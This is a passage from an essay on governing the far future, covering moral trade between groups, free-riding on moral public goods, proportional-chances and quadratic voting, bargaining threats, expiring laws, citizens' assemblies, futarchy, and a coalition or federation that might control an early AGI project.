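Some trades over the far future could be much larger. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people want a pleasant, fairly conventional society, while a small group wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the small group have all the other reachable galaxies. Groups could also trade because one is more patient than another, or more willing to accept a distant galaxy that might contain aliens.

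Lack of trust is the main practical obstacle, according to Ord. Victoria needs to know that Paul has really stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped without the deal. Occasional checks or a deposit can help with the first, but the second is harder, especially in long agreements, because even Paul may not know what he would otherwise have done in ten years' time. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, but enforcement doesn't show what people would have done without a contract. A single exchange of galaxies would require less ongoing trust than a promise to behave a certain way for a thousand years.

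Few institutions for moral trade exist today. Before the 2012 American presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match donations to the two main parties against each other and send the money to charities instead. It closed before completing any trades, and Ord presumes this was because of unresolved legal questions. He adds that a moral trade, like vote-trading, can make things worse by the standards of people outside the trade.

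### When both sides want everything

The division into 1 and 99 works because the larger group wants so little. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to achieve much less if both sides value all galaxies equally and want to use them differently. Any galaxy one side gains is then a loss to the other, unless they can find a use that satisfies both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise.

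In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that even a perfect compromise of this kind could only double what two equal groups get, since each already controls half of the resources. A hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal on a hundred different moral views, which probably doesn't exist. Similar views don't necessarily help. Two people who both value worship but believe in different gods may be able to offer each other less than either could offer an environmentalist.

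Goldstein and Salib reply that this argument treats the total as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. Trading would help both expand sooner, and since each year of delay puts more galaxies out of reach, both would gain even if they valued every galaxy equally. A civilisation that was worse at everything could still benefit by concentrating on what it was least bad at. New technology could also help everyone get more from the resources they already had.

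This is a good reason to expect trade to continue, but it doesn't remove the conflict. If specialisation raised the total from 100 to 120, two equal groups would have 60 each instead of 50, but each would still control only half of what it would need for the best future by its own standards. The gains might also shrink once everyone had the best possible technology, although Goldstein and Salib think useful new ideas might never run out.

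### Goods that everyone values a little

People could gain far more if their values partly overlap. A moral public good is something, such as poverty relief, that many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor imagine a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as happy civilisations. Suppose a galaxy of simulations is worth 1,000 points to its owner and nothing to anyone else, while a galaxy of happy civilisations is worth 1 point to everybody.

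- If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets 1,000 points.
- If everyone chooses happy civilisations, each person gets 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 points.

Everyone gains a thousandfold without becoming less selfish. Switching away from their simulations is worthwhile only if more than 1,000 people do it together. If 500 rulers divided all the galaxies equally among themselves, they would do better by keeping their simulations. This is why Davidson and his co-authors favour spreading power widely.

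However, each owner has a reason to free-ride, that is, to benefit from the others switching without switching themselves. Someone who kept their simulations while everyone else switched would get 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999 points, which is 999 more than if they had switched too. They would gain the same 999 points however many others switched. If everyone acted on this reasoning, they would each get only 1,000 points.

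A contract might take effect only once enough people had signed it, but each person would still prefer that others sign instead. Davidson and his co-authors were at first optimistic that superintelligent AI would make voluntary contracts work, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to pay for it.

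They therefore favour widely held power combined with taxation, so that people can vote for shared goods and a government can make everyone contribute. They illustrate this with a total wealth of $100 trillion and a population of ten billion. The numbers they use imply that each person's welfare is

√*b* + 0.025*s* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*

where *b* is what the person spends on basic needs, *s* is what they spend on simulations of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on the shared good.

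| Who decides | Basic needs, per decision-maker | Simulations, per decision-maker | Shared good, per decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dictator | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $400 | $9,600 | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $100 | $0 | $9,900 |

Acting together raises each person's welfare from 260 to 505. Welfare less than doubles because people in this example value simulations five billion times as much as the shared good, and only ten billion people can contribute to it.

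Taxation brings back some of the problems of majority rule, since a minority may have to pay for things it doesn't value. Voters might also prefer a good that fewer people share. Suppose that in a world of ten billion people, a billion nationalists value a benefit to their own nation 100 times as much as one that everyone values. They would do ten times better by cooperating with each other than with the whole world. And if people's values diverge completely, as they might after long reflection, there will be no shared good to pay for.

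The argument also fails for some kinds of preferences. Some people may spend a fixed share of their wealth on moral causes, however much good the money does. They wouldn't vote to spend more just because everyone else was contributing. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think people today often behave like this. Their evidence is that people rarely give much more after learning that some charities are extremely effective. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6 per cent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 per cent return.

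Spreading power can reduce spending on shared goods. Suppose each person insists on half a galaxy for private use before contributing anything, and wants no more than that for themselves. A dictator with a million galaxies would keep half of one and could devote the other 999,999.5 to the shared good. If a million people owned those galaxies instead, they would keep 500,000 between them, leaving only 500,000 for the shared good.

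Davidson and his co-authors also discuss a more speculative way to avoid free-riding, called evidential cooperation in large worlds. The idea is that the universe may contain huge numbers of people who think alike, so each person's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Even a dictator could then have a selfish reason to fund shared goods, which would weaken the case for spreading power. But the argument relies on a disputed theory of rational choice and on similar minds that we may never observe.

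### A parliament that might draw lots

Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, describe a voting rule called proportional-chances voting, which gives majorities a reason to compromise. They designed it for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct. That person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true. The delegates negotiate and then vote, expecting each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes.

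The same rule could help real groups that disagree about digital minds. In the earlier example, 60 people would each gain 1 point from a ban and 40 would each lose 10. Suppose a compromise that allowed digital minds only in distant galaxies gave the 60 people 0.8 points each and the 40 people 9 each, compared with their worst outcomes. The 60 would reject it under majority rule, because they could impose a complete ban and get 1 point each. Under proportional chances, the 60 could expect only 0.6 points each without a deal and the 40 only 4, so everyone would prefer the compromise.

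Proportional chances would also help the two groups with 100 galaxies. If the fallback is a fixed split of 80 and 20, the larger group already has all it wants and no reason to trade. But if the fallback is a lottery that gives the larger group an 80 per cent chance of getting everything and the smaller group a 20 per cent chance, both do better by agreeing that the larger group gets 1 galaxy and the smaller group gets 99.

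But someone using the parliament to think through their own uncertainty doesn't have to draw lots. Newberry and Ord suggest pretending that the imaginary delegates expect a lottery, then choosing the option with the most votes. Real delegates would discover the trick. In a genuine lottery, a view with 1 per cent of the votes would have a 1 per cent chance of deciding the whole future, with no second draw. Everyone would have a strong reason to compromise first, but negotiations can fail.

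If the parliament handles questions separately, delegates can't easily give way on a question they care little about in return for support on another. They may end up with a series of decisions that they all like less than some other series. Settling every question at once would avoid this, but Newberry and Ord think it would be too complicated to be of much practical use.

Dividing the resources themselves in proportion to support would avoid the gamble. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, splitting their donations among the causes that different moral theories recommend. Proportional division works for galaxies and money, but not for a question such as whether to send any ships at all.

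### Paying for extra votes

Quadratic voting, which the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, lets people show how much they care without negotiating. In one version, everyone receives the same number of credits to spend across many questions, and casting *v* votes on a question costs *v*² credits, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Because each extra vote costs more than the last, someone who cares ten times as much about a question should buy about ten times as many votes on it. If every vote cost the same, people would have more reason to spend all their credits on one question.

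In the dispute over digital minds, the 60 people who mildly favour a ban might cast one vote each, and the 40 who strongly oppose it might cast ten each. The ban would lose by 400 votes to 60. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used a form of quadratic voting in 2019 to prioritise spending bills, a much smaller problem than dividing galaxies.

The credits show how much a voter cares about one question compared with the others on the ballot, but not whether one person cares more than another overall. Quadratic voting still picks a winner, so the 60 would get nothing, whereas the compromise would give them most of what they wanted.

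Groups can also cheat by spreading their credits among more people. One person with 100 credits can cast ten votes on a question, but 100 people with one credit each can cast 100 votes between them. This would be a serious weakness if people could copy themselves. Making someone share an ordinary vote with their copies removes the advantage of copying, but a voter who shared 100 credits with 99 copies could still turn ten votes into 100.

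### Bargaining under threat

Threats could cancel out the gains from bargaining. A threat is a commitment to make the other side worse off unless it gives something up, whereas refusing to trade leaves the other side no worse off than if the two had never met. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his bargaining theory to situations where threats can play a role.

Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies. They value every galaxy equally and would get nothing without a deal, so they agree to take 50 each. Then the first group commits itself to an action that, if the talks failed, would harm the second group by the equivalent of 40 galaxies and itself by 10. The starting points in Nash's formula are now −10 and −40, and the solution becomes 65 galaxies for the first group and 35 for the second. The first group has gained 15 galaxies without having to carry out its threat.

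Moral concern can make people easier to threaten. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from him by threatening to mistreat animals. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples. Cooperation may increase the danger, because a group that shares a moral goal can be threatened with something that all its members hate.

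The damage would be much greater if people carried out their threats. Suppose trade raises the value of the future from 50 points to 95 out of 100, but 1 per cent of all resources go into carrying out threats. If each of those units of resources does as much harm as 50 units could do good, the loss is 50 points, more than the 45 gained from trade. People who think suffering matters much more than happiness would put the loss higher.

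Moral trade could also encourage milder forms of extortion. Ord mentions that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat hoping that others will pay him to stop. He expects people to stop offering such deals if the deals clearly make things worse. Refusing to negotiate would protect people from false bargains, but not from someone willing to carry out a threat.

A constitution could forbid threats and require courts to ignore them when deciding what each side would have had without a deal. But courts would have to distinguish a threat from a plan someone would have carried out anyway, which is as hard as finding out whether Paul would have given up meat without being paid. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that a legal system able to prevent threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone, but they think people should try hard to prevent them, even if that means giving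 up a lot.

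## Deciding repeatedly under constitutional limits

Goldstein and Salib think the far future needs better versions of institutions most democracies already have, such as courts that enforce bargains and punish threats, rather than a special procedure for settling everything. Elected governments would keep making decisions a few at a time within constitutional limits, while markets allocated most resources. Goldstein and Salib compare today's pessimists to Marx, who noticed real dangers in industrialisation, such as downward pressure on wages and concentrated wealth, but wrongly predicted a crisis. Voters responded to these dangers by building welfare states, which nobody could have planned in detail.

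### Five arguments for democracy

Goldstein and Salib ask whether five standard arguments for democracy would still hold in the far future. One is that voting pools knowledge. They expect this argument to weaken, because better technology should make individual predictions so accurate that counting votes adds little.

Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the argument about public goods to weaken. Imagine a ruler of 1,000 people who can either hand out 1,000 points or spend the same money on research worth 5 points to each person. A dictator who needs ten supporters can give them 100 points each, so he neglects research. A president who needs 501 votes could give each supporter only about 2 points, so research wins her more support. But this explains only why leaders provide what present voters want. They add that people who expected to live for thousands of years would have selfish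 reasons to care about the distant future.

They are less sure about the argument from commitment. Rich people who fear a revolution may promise to share their wealth, but poor people know that the promise may be broken once the danger passes. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise believable, because the vote is hard to take back. Future technology could weaken this argument by making revolts impossible, or strengthen it by making them more dangerous.

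Goldstein and Salib think the other two arguments, about compromise and correcting errors, will probably grow stronger. The far future may contain enhanced humans, uploaded people and many kinds of AI, so disagreements could be wider and fights over them more destructive. Democratic debate may also improve people's values. Someone could avoid unwelcome moral truths by keeping away from other people, but he couldn't seek converts without risking being persuaded himself. This argument is less reassuring if a group can retreat to a galaxy of its own, defend it easily and design its own descendants.

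The argument about errors holds even if voters don't know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and elect someone else. Goldstein and Salib expect this to matter more when the range of possible futures is wider and a dictator might live for thousands of years.

### Mistakes that voters can't see or undo

Voters can correct a mistake through elections only if they notice the harm and can still reverse its cause. They couldn't call back ships that no later craft can catch, and they might not notice the mistreatment of digital minds that never complain.

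Goldstein and Salib are fairly relaxed about who gets the first claim to space, because they think clear property rights, even for whoever arrives first, tend to work better than common ownership. Trade later moves resources to people who can use them better. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. But the American government could break up Standard Oil in 1911 because it was stronger than the company. It could not have done the same to the owner of a well-defended galaxy. Trade might put that galaxy to better use, but the first owner would sell only at a price that left him at least as well off.

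They also doubt that locked-in values would matter much, since markets serve selfish people well. They admit that this depends on how welfare is defined. If welfare means getting what one wants, a society of satisfied people is doing well. If it also requires friendship or knowledge, people could want the wrong things and never vote for a change.

### A narrow target

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very good futures are a narrow target, so a society could miss most of what was possible without anyone complaining. They call a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. Their test case is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and a restored natural world (also in MacAskill 2025, *Better Futures*). This society could fall short of mostly great, though many readers would call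 it that. If creating more happy lives makes the world better, a society this small achieves almost none of the possible value. If digital minds matter and people own them as software, it may contain a vast injustice. But giving those minds full voting rights could also be a disaster if human values are what matter and digital voters soon outnumber humans. Often no choice looks safe on every reasonable moral view.

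They illustrate the problem by treating the value of the future as the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 1. A future that scores 0.9 on four factors and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.74 but a product of only 0.07. The average product across futures is about 0.03. One future in a thousand reaches 0.48 or more, and only about 1.5 per cent reach half of that, 0.24.

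The result depends heavily on assuming that the five factors are independent. If they all rose and fell together, perhaps because good government improved them all, about 13 per cent of futures would be mostly great. The result also depends on the choice to multiply the scores. Someone who added them would count the future with one bad factor as a good one.

If value grows in proportion to resources, the target is even narrower. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. People who think one happy galaxy is nearly as good as a billion can reject this conclusion. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that many such views still require a future with almost nothing bad in it.

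In MacAskill's judgment, humanity's chance of surviving this century is above 80 per cent, but a surviving civilisation would probably achieve less than a tenth of the value it could. If the figures were exactly 80 per cent and a tenth, removing all risk to survival would add 2 per cent of the best feasible value, while making a surviving civilisation's future as good as possible would add 72 per cent.

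People can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Forethought compares this to powered flight, where very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at those arrangements. Ordinary politicians mostly aim at winning the next election instead. Goldstein and Salib can reply, as they do to viatopia, that democracy would still be the best choice if every other system achieved less. This seems right, since a committee or dictator could miss a narrow target too. But democracies would still need a way to look for mistakes that nobody complains about, and to keep their choices open in the meantime.

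### Laws that expire

In a 1789 letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson proposed that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. He thought the earth belongs to the living, so no generation may bind the next. He calculated from a French table of deaths that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. After that, most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead.

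Jefferson didn't think the power to repeal old laws was enough, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all prevent a majority from repealing a law it dislikes. A law that expires doesn't need to be repealed. But his figure of 19 years depends on the death rate. If only one adult in a thousand died each year, the same calculation would give about 690 years.

Madison's reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), raised practical objections. Regular renewal would create new factions, and a government might lapse before a replacement was ready. Property would lose value as the renewal date approached, because nobody would know which rights would survive. Madison also thought that the living owe something for the improvements they inherit, and that some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, benefit people not yet born. He preferred to assume that people consent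 to a constitution unless they say otherwise.

Constitutions seldom last long even without expiry dates. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton counted 792 constitutional systems in independent states since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. They estimated that more than half of constitutions last less than 20 years. According to the description of their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, half end within 19 years, the same period as Jefferson's limit. Lifespans vary widely by region. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found that 95 constitutions in Western Europe and North America had lasted 43 years on average.

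Elkins and colleagues found that wars and other crises often bring constitutions down, in part because they tempt leaders to exceed their powers. Constitutions last longer if people saw their adoption as legitimate and if they are fairly easy to amend. *The Endurance of State Constitutions* (2014) adds that groups that help to write and maintain a constitution have a stake in its survival. Frequent replacement doesn't necessarily bring reform. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, but Elkins and colleagues found that its pattern of government stayed much the same.

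This evidence favours regular review over automatic expiry. Every twenty years, New York asks its voters whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. If they say no, the existing constitution stays in force, as it did after the votes of 1957, 1977, 1997 and 2017. This gives each generation a chance to revise the constitution without risking the gap that Madison feared.

Expiry dates are also safer for permissions than for protections. If a permit to launch ships lapses after ten years, people can still choose whether to launch, but if a ban lapses, the first company to launch could remove that choice permanently. Automatic expiry gives power to anyone who would benefit from a protection lapsing. If renewing a bill of rights took two thirds of the vote, slightly more than a third of voters could end it.

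### Assemblies chosen by lot

A citizens' assembly is a group of randomly chosen people who study a question, hear from experts and make recommendations. Members don't have to win re-election, and each has much more influence than a voter in a referendum, so they have a better reason to study the question. Some assemblies have advised on a single question, while the council in East Belgium is permanent.

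| Assembly | Members | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 2016–18 | 99 citizens and a chair | Abortion and four other subjects | Recommended repealing the abortion ban; voters agreed in 2018 |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from around the world | Climate and ecological crisis | Issued a declaration at the COP26 climate summit; no government had to act on it |
| Belgian panel on AI, 2024 | 60 residents | European policy on AI | Gave advice during Belgium's presidency of the EU Council |
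| East Belgium, since 2019 | Permanent council of 24 | Choosing subjects for other assemblies | Can put subjects on the political agenda |

*The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) calls the East Belgian council the world's first permanent one. Ireland's assembly had the clearest effect, probably because other institutions took up its work. As *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains, Irish recommendations go to a parliamentary committee, which reports to the government. The constitution then required a referendum, in which 66 per cent voted for repeal. But an assembly can't guarantee public support. In March 2024, after a later assembly had called for changes to the constitution's wording on families and care, 68 and 74 per cent of Irish voters rejected the government's two amendments. The government had altered the assembly's proposals, which may partly explain the defeat.

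Small assemblies can also misrepresent the public by chance. If 45 per cent of people favour a plan, about one in six randomly chosen 99-member assemblies will start with a majority for it. With 1,000 members, fewer than one in a thousand would. A higher threshold also helps, and *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that organisers often pass on only recommendations with more than 75 per cent support.

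For an irreversible step, an assembly would be more useful as an adviser than as the final judge. In Oregon, small panels of citizens have studied ballot proposals and then written statements about them for all voters to read. A worldwide assembly could do the same before a vote on settling space. A new assembly every ten years could look for harms that no voter had complained about, though it would still share the moral blind spots of its time.

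### Voting on goals and betting on policies

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), Robin Hanson proposed a different system, called futarchy, in which voters and their representatives decide how to measure national welfare and betting markets determine the policies. A few cryptocurrency projects have used versions of it, but no country has.

Suppose the welfare index runs from 0 to 100, and a contract pays one dollar for each point it reaches in ten years. Traders buy and sell the contract in two markets. Trades in the first count only if the government adopts a policy, and trades in the second only if it doesn't. If the price is $62 in the first market and $58 in the second, the government adopts the policy and everyone in the second market gets their money back. Someone who thinks the policy would bring the index to only 55 can sell at $62 and expect to make $7. This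 gives people with good information a reason to trade on it and people without any a reason to stay out.

This incentive shrinks quickly over longer periods. If money elsewhere earns 3 per cent a year, a $7 profit a century from now is worth about 36 cents today, and one 500 years away is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. The organisers could prevent this by investing the traders' stakes, so that the winners collected centuries of growth as well. But the traders would still be dead before the market settled. They could profit in their lifetimes only by selling to someone who had come to agree with them, so they might do better to predict the next buyer's opinion than what will happen in 2500. The market would work best where evidence arrives gradually, for example about whether a new settlement is prospering.

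Extinction is especially hard for traders to price, because none of them would be alive to collect. Suppose a risky plan has a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity and otherwise brings the index to 70. If extinction counts as zero, the plan's expected score is 63, so a safe alternative that scores 65 is better. But traders may ignore the chance of extinction and price the risky plan at $70, and the government would then choose it.

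Prices can also mislead if officials make the final decision. If traders expect a launch only in peacetime, the price for launching will be high because peace is good, even if the launch itself does harm. Voters would have to define welfare correctly too. If their index ignored digital minds, the markets would reward policies that exploited those minds.

### A world government, a coalition or a federation

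These tools assume that a government exists at the right scale. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how a world government might appear without anyone having voted for one. If the first project to build AGI soon develops superintelligence, it might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm its rivals and stop anyone else from catching up. The project's governing board would then decide what happened. MacAskill and Hadshar think this is plausible enough to plan for, but don't claim to know how likely it is.

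In that scenario, MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a coalition of democratic governments to a company, a single state or a body representing all countries. Companies have no experience of governing political power, and their chief executives could become dictators. Several governments could restrain each other. If four leaders had to agree to make the project autocratic, and each had a 20 per cent chance of wanting to, the chance that all four would want to is 0.16 per cent, assuming their ambitions are independent. A 5 per cent chance of a crisis that made all four want emergency powers would make the risk about 30 times higher. A commenter made a similar point and would rather design institutions that can survive several failures at once.

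They think including all countries would add relatively little, because going from one ruler to representing a hundred million people is a much larger proportional increase than going from hundreds of millions to eight billion. But the eight countries they consider likely members, including the United States, Germany and Japan, have only about 9 per cent of the world's people. Most of the other 91 per cent would probably not accept that leaving them out matters little. They tentatively recommend giving outsiders major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, partly to keep outsiders from attacking the project. They think the possibility of a world government makes these features more attractive, but don't claim that they are best overall.

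Inside the coalition, each country would have a fixed share of votes, weighted roughly by population. Giving every country one vote would favour small countries, while giving every person one vote would reward whichever country created new citizens fastest. Fixed shares would become unfair if populations later changed a lot, which is one reason MacAskill and Hadshar want the arrangement to be temporary. Their precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them in 1973. But Intelsat's members still needed each other when they renegotiated. A coalition that controlled a superintelligence might need nobody outside it, and its strongest member could refuse to give up a favourable share.

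Goldstein and Salib imagine a looser federation, in which planets mostly govern themselves and the rules become weaker as they cover more territory. People could then notice mistakes more easily by comparing their own society with others. Suppose each of ten regions has an independent 10 per cent chance of locking in terrible values. On average one region would still be lost, but the chance of losing all ten would be one in ten billion, and the surviving regions might help the lost ones. But a federation weak enough to leave its members alone may also be too weak to stop one of them from enslaving its digital minds.

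Distance would limit any common government. Getting an answer from the nearest star would take more than eight years, and a message would take about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A galaxy-wide vote every twenty years would be impossible, so distant settlements would have to correct their own mistakes. They could be sure of sharing only the rules their founders took with them, and people would have to agree on those rules before the first ships left.
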